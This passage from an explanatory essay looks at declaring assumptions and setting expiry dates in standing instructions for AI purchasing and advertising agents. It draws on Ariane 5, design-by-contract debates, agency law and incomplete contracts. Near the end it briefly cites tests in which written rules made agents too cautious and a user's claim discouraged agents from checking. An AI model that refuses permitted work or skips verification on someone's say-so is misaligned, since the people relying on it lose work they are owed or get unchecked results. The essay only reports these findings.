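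However, a list of assumptions can be useful without being complete. It only has to cover those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, which were four of the nine in the manager's table. It can leave out assumptions that are very unlikely to fail, such as the absence of sea monsters.

This reply is weak because the manager can apply the two tests only to assumptions that have already come to mind, and may misjudge those. Dewar and colleagues expect the most serious disruption from judgements that an organisation has come to treat as facts, and a manager who is certain about the product will write "no" in the column for vulnerability. Unlikely failures also add up. If the instruction depends on another 100 assumptions, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing within six months, none would deserve a line of its own, but the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%.

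It is harder to support the claim that the most dangerous assumptions are the ones nobody thinks of. Dewar and colleagues say implicit assumptions are the hardest to spot and probably the most worthwhile to find. But they also think missing a few in one round of planning matters much less than working on the most important ones already found, since each round adds to the list. They base both views on experience and offer no measurements.

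Well-known disasters are a biased sample, too, because nobody writes a report about a failure that somebody foresaw and prevented. A failure also isn't more expensive just because nobody thought of it. An order for a discontinued product wastes $9,000 whether or not the manager considered the possibility in March. Unforeseen failures do more damage mainly because they last longer, and an expiry can shorten them.

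### A rough estimate

How much declarations miss is therefore a question of quantity. Let *d* be the share of harmful failures that involve a declared assumption, *m* the share of those that the agent or its software notices, and *r* the share of noticed failures that somebody then handles well. Declarations prevent

*d* × *m* × *r*

of all harmful failures. With *d* = 0.6, *m* = 0.7 and *r* = 0.8, that is about 34%. Out of 100 failures, 40 involve something the manager never declared, 18 go unnoticed, 8 lead to the wrong response, and declarations prevent the other 34.

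These inputs are illustrative, since nobody appears to have measured them for standing instructions. The table shows how much the result depends on each.

| Case | *d* | *m* | *r* | Failures prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 34% |
| The manager declares everything that later fails | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 56% |
| The agent notices every declared failure | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 48% |
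| Somebody handles every noticed failure well | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 42% |
| The manager declares more, but the agent notices only a fifth of the extra failures | 0.8 | 0.575 | 0.8 | 37% |
| The agent has to remember to look, and does so as rarely as in *PM-Bench* | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 8% |

A complete list of assumptions would help most, but it is the only one of these improvements that nobody can make. A manager can write a longer list, but the last assumptions added will often be too vague to confirm from any record, so the gain may be small. The last row uses the best result that a single agent achieved on the hidden-channel tasks. That result is a good reason to have ordinary software do the checking.

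The model gives every failure equal weight, however much loss it causes. If the sceptic is right that undeclared failures are worse, and each causes three times as much loss as a declared one, the same declarations prevent only 19% of the total loss, compared with 34% when all failures count equally. That reduction is still worth a few lines of text.

Expiry limits the harm from failures that nobody declared. Suppose the manager renews an instruction every *T* days, and each renewal has a probability *g* of revealing that something is wrong. As with the reviews that could miss a failure, a fault lasts about half a term until the first renewal and another full term for each renewal that misses it. On average, that comes to

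*T*/2 + *T*(1/*g* − 1) = *T*(1/*g* − 1/2)

days. With monthly renewals (*T* = 30) and *g* = 0.25, that is 105 days. Renewing twice as often would cut it to about 53 days and double the manager's work. Better questions that doubled *g* to 0.5 would cut it to 45 days.

These inputs are also illustrative. If the manager spotted 25% of faults immediately and never spotted the other 75%, those would last until something else exposed them.

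The advertising agent spends $400 a day, so a fault lasting 105 days costs $42,000. If the fault would otherwise have run for a year and cost $146,000, monthly renewal removes 71% of the loss. Applying that saving to the 66% of failures that declarations don't prevent brings the total reduction to about 81%, more than half of it from renewal. The benefit would be much smaller if somebody would have found the mistake within a few months anyway.

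Monthly renewal helps the purchasing agent less because the agent loses a large amount with each order. It places one or two orders in 105 days, and the first has already wasted $9,000. Avoiding these losses depends more on the manager declaring the right assumption.

### Ariane 5

The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996, shows that an assumption can fail even when engineers have thought about it. About 37 seconds into the flight, the rocket swerved, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to software reused from the previous rocket, Ariane 4.

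The software belonged to a unit that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. One of its routines converted a number related to horizontal speed, called the horizontal bias, into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number didn't fit. The conversion failed, and the unit shut itself down. Its backup, which ran the same software, had done so a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then processed the unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

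The engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that could cause it. They protected four and left three unprotected to keep the unit's computer below 80% of its capacity, reasoning that those three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. Several of the companies involved agreed to this. But the Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the three variables, and the partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification.

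In RAND's terms, the engineers knew this assumption was load-bearing and judged that it wasn't vulnerable, but they overlooked that their judgement depended on the trajectory. The source code contained no explanation for leaving the three variables unprotected, and the volume of documents made the assumption hard for outside reviewers to find.

The Board thought that a "declaration of limitation" in the specification, stating the conditions the unit could handle, would have exposed the mismatch. It wanted one for every device that a mission depends on.

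An end time would have worked too, and nobody would have needed to think about the horizontal bias. The routine helped align the unit before launch and had no use after liftoff. It kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of a requirement more than ten years old. On earlier rockets, leaving it running let the crew restart an interrupted countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment, and they had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they didn't want to change software that worked.

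The routine was following a standing instruction whose reason no longer applied. The first item in *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, published by the European Space Agency, is to switch off the alignment function right after lift-off and to run no software in flight unless it is needed.

The response to the error also did a lot of damage. The software detected that the conversion had failed, but the specification required the unit to shut down after any such error. Its designers had in mind random hardware faults, which a working backup can cover, whereas a design fault affects both units at once. The Board suggested that the unit could have kept sending its best estimate of the rocket's orientation. In the model's terms, *m* was 1 for this failure and *r* was 0.

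### Whether a stated precondition would have saved the rocket

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, argue that a stated precondition would "probably" have prevented what they call a $500-million software error. In the method they recommend, which gives the article its title, each piece of software states what must be true before it runs and what it guarantees afterwards. They point out that the engineers' analysis was correct for Ariane 4. The mistake was to reuse the routine without a precise statement of what it required, such as

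`horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias`

They expect most of the benefit to come from people reading the precondition. A competent quality team would check that every use of the routine met it, and would find that Ariane 5's did not.

Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, replies that a written precondition would have prevented the Ariane 5 failure only if several other conditions had been met. Someone had to write the precondition correctly, although the engineers thought the failure improbable. Reviewers with the right expertise had to read the code and give this precondition enough attention among many others. They also needed the Ariane 5 trajectory, which the partners had deliberately left out.

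Even with hindsight, Jézéquel and Meyer proposed a precondition that was wrong. It applied to a number that was already an integer, but the error occurred during the conversion to an integer. It also set no lower limit, so it would have accepted any negative number, however large.

Garlington gives no probabilities for these six steps. If each had a 90% chance of going right, independently of the others, all six would go right 53% of the time, or 26% of the time at 80% each. The true chance could be higher because the steps are probably not independent. A team careful enough to write the precondition correctly is also more likely to review it properly. Garlington also objects that preconditions take time away from other safety work and that the extra code makes software more complicated.

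Checking the precondition during the flight would not have helped by itself, because a violation would have counted as an error and the specification required the unit to shut down after any error.

As the debate continued online, Robert Dewar, a programming-language expert (not the Dewar of the RAND reports), thought that almost any extra care in this area would have prevented the crash. Jézéquel answered that stated preconditions are neither sufficient nor strictly necessary, but that checking a component's specification before reusing it somewhere new is necessary. Wes Groleau, a software engineer, predicted that any list of a device's limits would almost certainly be incomplete, but thought that the effort of writing one "might" have prevented the failure.

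"Might" seems fairer than "probably". The precondition could have helped only if somebody had compared it with the trajectory. The Board and Garlington agree that a ground test using the Ariane 5 trajectory would have exposed the fault, with or without a written precondition. A declaration is useful largely because it prompts somebody to make such a comparison.

The manager faces the same risk if a colleague copies the purchasing instruction for a second factory. The manager left out the assumption that 200 units last until a delivery arrives, because the first factory uses about 50 a week and deliveries take one week. At a factory that uses 250 a week, 200 units would run out before a delivery arrived. Anyone who copies an instruction should recheck the assumptions its author left out because they seemed safe, as well as those on the list.

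### The catch-all clause

The last trigger in the manager's instruction tells the agent to ask "if anything else you read suggests that these orders no longer make sense". The law has a similar rule for people who act on behalf of others, set out in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American agency law. The *Restatement* is a useful model for a catch-all clause, but it covers human and corporate agents, so it doesn't settle how a court would treat software.

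Under section 3.09, an agent's authority can end by agreement or when something happens from which "the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal no longer would assent". *Implied Termination* (2016), a passage from an online textbook, gives the example of an agent who is told to buy silver, after which the price doubles overnight. Even if the principal never mentioned a maximum price, a reasonable agent would stop, or at least ask.

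The word "should" makes the Restatement's rule stricter than the one in Levesque and colleagues' theory, in which an agent may drop a goal once it believes the reason for it has gone. An agent that overlooks an obvious sign can't excuse itself by saying it never drew the conclusion. The agent's belief must also be reasonable at the time it acts, so permission given in March covers an order in June only if the agent can still reasonably believe in June that the manager wants it.

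However, the rule depends on what the agent can find out. If the principal cancels the agent's authority, or a human principal dies, the authority ends only when the agent has notice of the cancellation or death. The purchasing agent had no evidence in June that the company had dropped the product. A human buyer with the same information would probably have placed the same order, and would have had the authority to do so. A catch-all clause therefore covers unlisted changes only if the agent can see some sign of them.

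A principal may also still be liable to outsiders after an agent's authority ends. Under section 3.11, an agent keeps its "apparent authority" for as long as the people it deals with can reasonably believe that it still acts for the principal. If the instruction lapses on 31 May and the supplier doesn't know, the company might still have to pay for an order the agent places in June. The manager can reduce this risk by telling the supplier the end date, as well as having the order system block late orders.

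### Giving the agent a principle to apply

"No longer make sense" is vague, and the agent has to work out why the orders made sense in the first place. Companies that buy services under long-term contracts have a similar problem when something happens that the contract doesn't cover. Frydlinger and Hart (2023), in *Overcoming contractual incompleteness*, suggest writing general principles, such as loyalty and equity, into the contract and using them to find a solution that both sides consider reasonable.

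In their main example, a health authority pays a group of doctors to look after hospital patients. Then fewer family doctors care for their own patients in hospital, and the group's workload rises. The authority can make a concession, such as paying for more staff. The concession ranges from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything that would be appropriate). Each side gives some weight λ to the other's interests and 1 − λ to its own.

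In a simple version of their model, the concession costs the authority as much as it benefits the doctors, and a parameter for how people trade off the two sides' interests is set at ½. The authority then thinks that the right concession is

λ² / (λ² + (1 − λ)²)

and the doctors think that it is 1 minus that. If neither side cares about the other (λ = 0), the authority wants to concede nothing and the doctors feel entitled to everything. With λ = 0.4, they want 0.31 and 0.69, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.38. This matters because people who feel cheated tend to put in less effort.

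Frydlinger and Hart assume that written principles raise λ, so their model is not evidence of this effect. They also describe contracts in which the approach seems to have worked, though Frydlinger helped develop the approach.

The purchasing agent has no salary or workload to bargain over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that an AI agent and its designer in principle share the same goal, but that conflicts can still arise wherever the stated goal differs from what people want. A more important difference here is that both sides in Frydlinger and Hart's model can see that the unusual situation has arisen, whereas on 10 May only the company knew.

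Principles can still help once the agent sees new information. The manager could add, "The purpose of these orders is to keep production of this product supplied for about ten weeks at a time." An agent that reads an email about the final production run can then compare it with that purpose. It also has less reason to ask about a change of salesperson, so stating the purpose might reduce false alarms.

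Contracts between people rely on unwritten terms too. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that law and culture supply many of these, such as the understanding that nobody has to pay for rotten peas, and that AI systems need to learn to fill gaps in the same way. Language models have learned much of this shared knowledge from their training text. That text is less likely to cover one company's customs, such as whether it keeps spare parts for products it no longer makes.

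Some contracts are incomplete on purpose. The parties plan to renegotiate when they know more, or they leave a question for somebody better informed to settle. The manager can likewise set a renewal date for revisiting the instruction, and name the head of production planning as a backup contact for questions it leaves open.

### Whether a list excuses what it leaves out

Lawyers have a maxim that mentioning one thing implies the exclusion of others, and an agent could read the manager's instruction that way. Suppose it sees an email saying that the factory will move to another city in July. The instruction mentions the product, the design, the stock count and the supplier, but not the address, so the agent might decide that the move doesn't matter and send $9,000 of parts to an empty building.

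Nobody appears to have tested whether lists of assumptions have this effect on AI agents, and the nearest evidence is mixed. The user's claim about the reservation in Zhao and colleagues' study seemed to discourage older agents from checking, while the written rules in Xiao and colleagues' tests made agents too cautious. People can misread a partial list. A programmer who saw that four variables in the Ariane code were protected could easily have concluded, as the original engineers had, that the other three were safe.

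The better an agent is at catching failures without the list, the more harm it could do by reading the list too literally. In the 34% example, 40 of every 100 failures involve undeclared assumptions. If the list caused the agent to miss 4 of these that it would otherwise have caught, declarations would prevent a net 30 failures instead of 34. If the agent would have caught 20 of them without the list but caught none with it, the net benefit would fall to 14.

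A sentence such as "These are examples of changes that matter, and other changes may matter just as much" is an easy precaution to add and would be easy to test. Researchers could give agents the same job with no list, with a list, and with a list plus that sentence, then show each agent an email about the move and count the orders.

### Agents that work it out for themselves

Many declarations may become unnecessary if agents get good enough at filling in what any sensible employee would know. Any good language model, if asked, can explain that buying parts makes sense only while the company makes the product.

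An agent could probably infer many assumptions without a declaration. If it could infer half of the undeclared ones, *d* would rise from 0.6 to 0.8, and the share of failures prevented would rise from 34% to 45%. If *m* and *r* also rose to 0.95, that share would reach 72%. Managers could then stop declaring obvious assumptions and instead work on giving the agent access to better records.

An agent can know that an assumption matters without knowing whether it is true. Zhao and colleagues' proof implies that even the most capable agent can't detect a failure that leaves no trace in anything it can read. If a fifth of harmful failures leave no such trace, perfect inference, checking and handling would prevent only 80% of harmful failures, unless the agent asked the right person at the right time. It could ask more often, but that would take more of the manager's attention.

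Only the principal knows some of the facts behind an instruction. Suppose the manager chose 500 units rather than 300 because a large customer had said privately that it would double its order. If the customer changes its mind over the phone, the change won't appear in any database, and the agent had no way of knowing that the quantity depended on the customer. With more capable agents, it may hardly be worth writing "we still make this product", but it would still be worth writing "I chose 500 because I expect a bigger order that isn't in the system yet, so ask me on 1 May whether it has come through".
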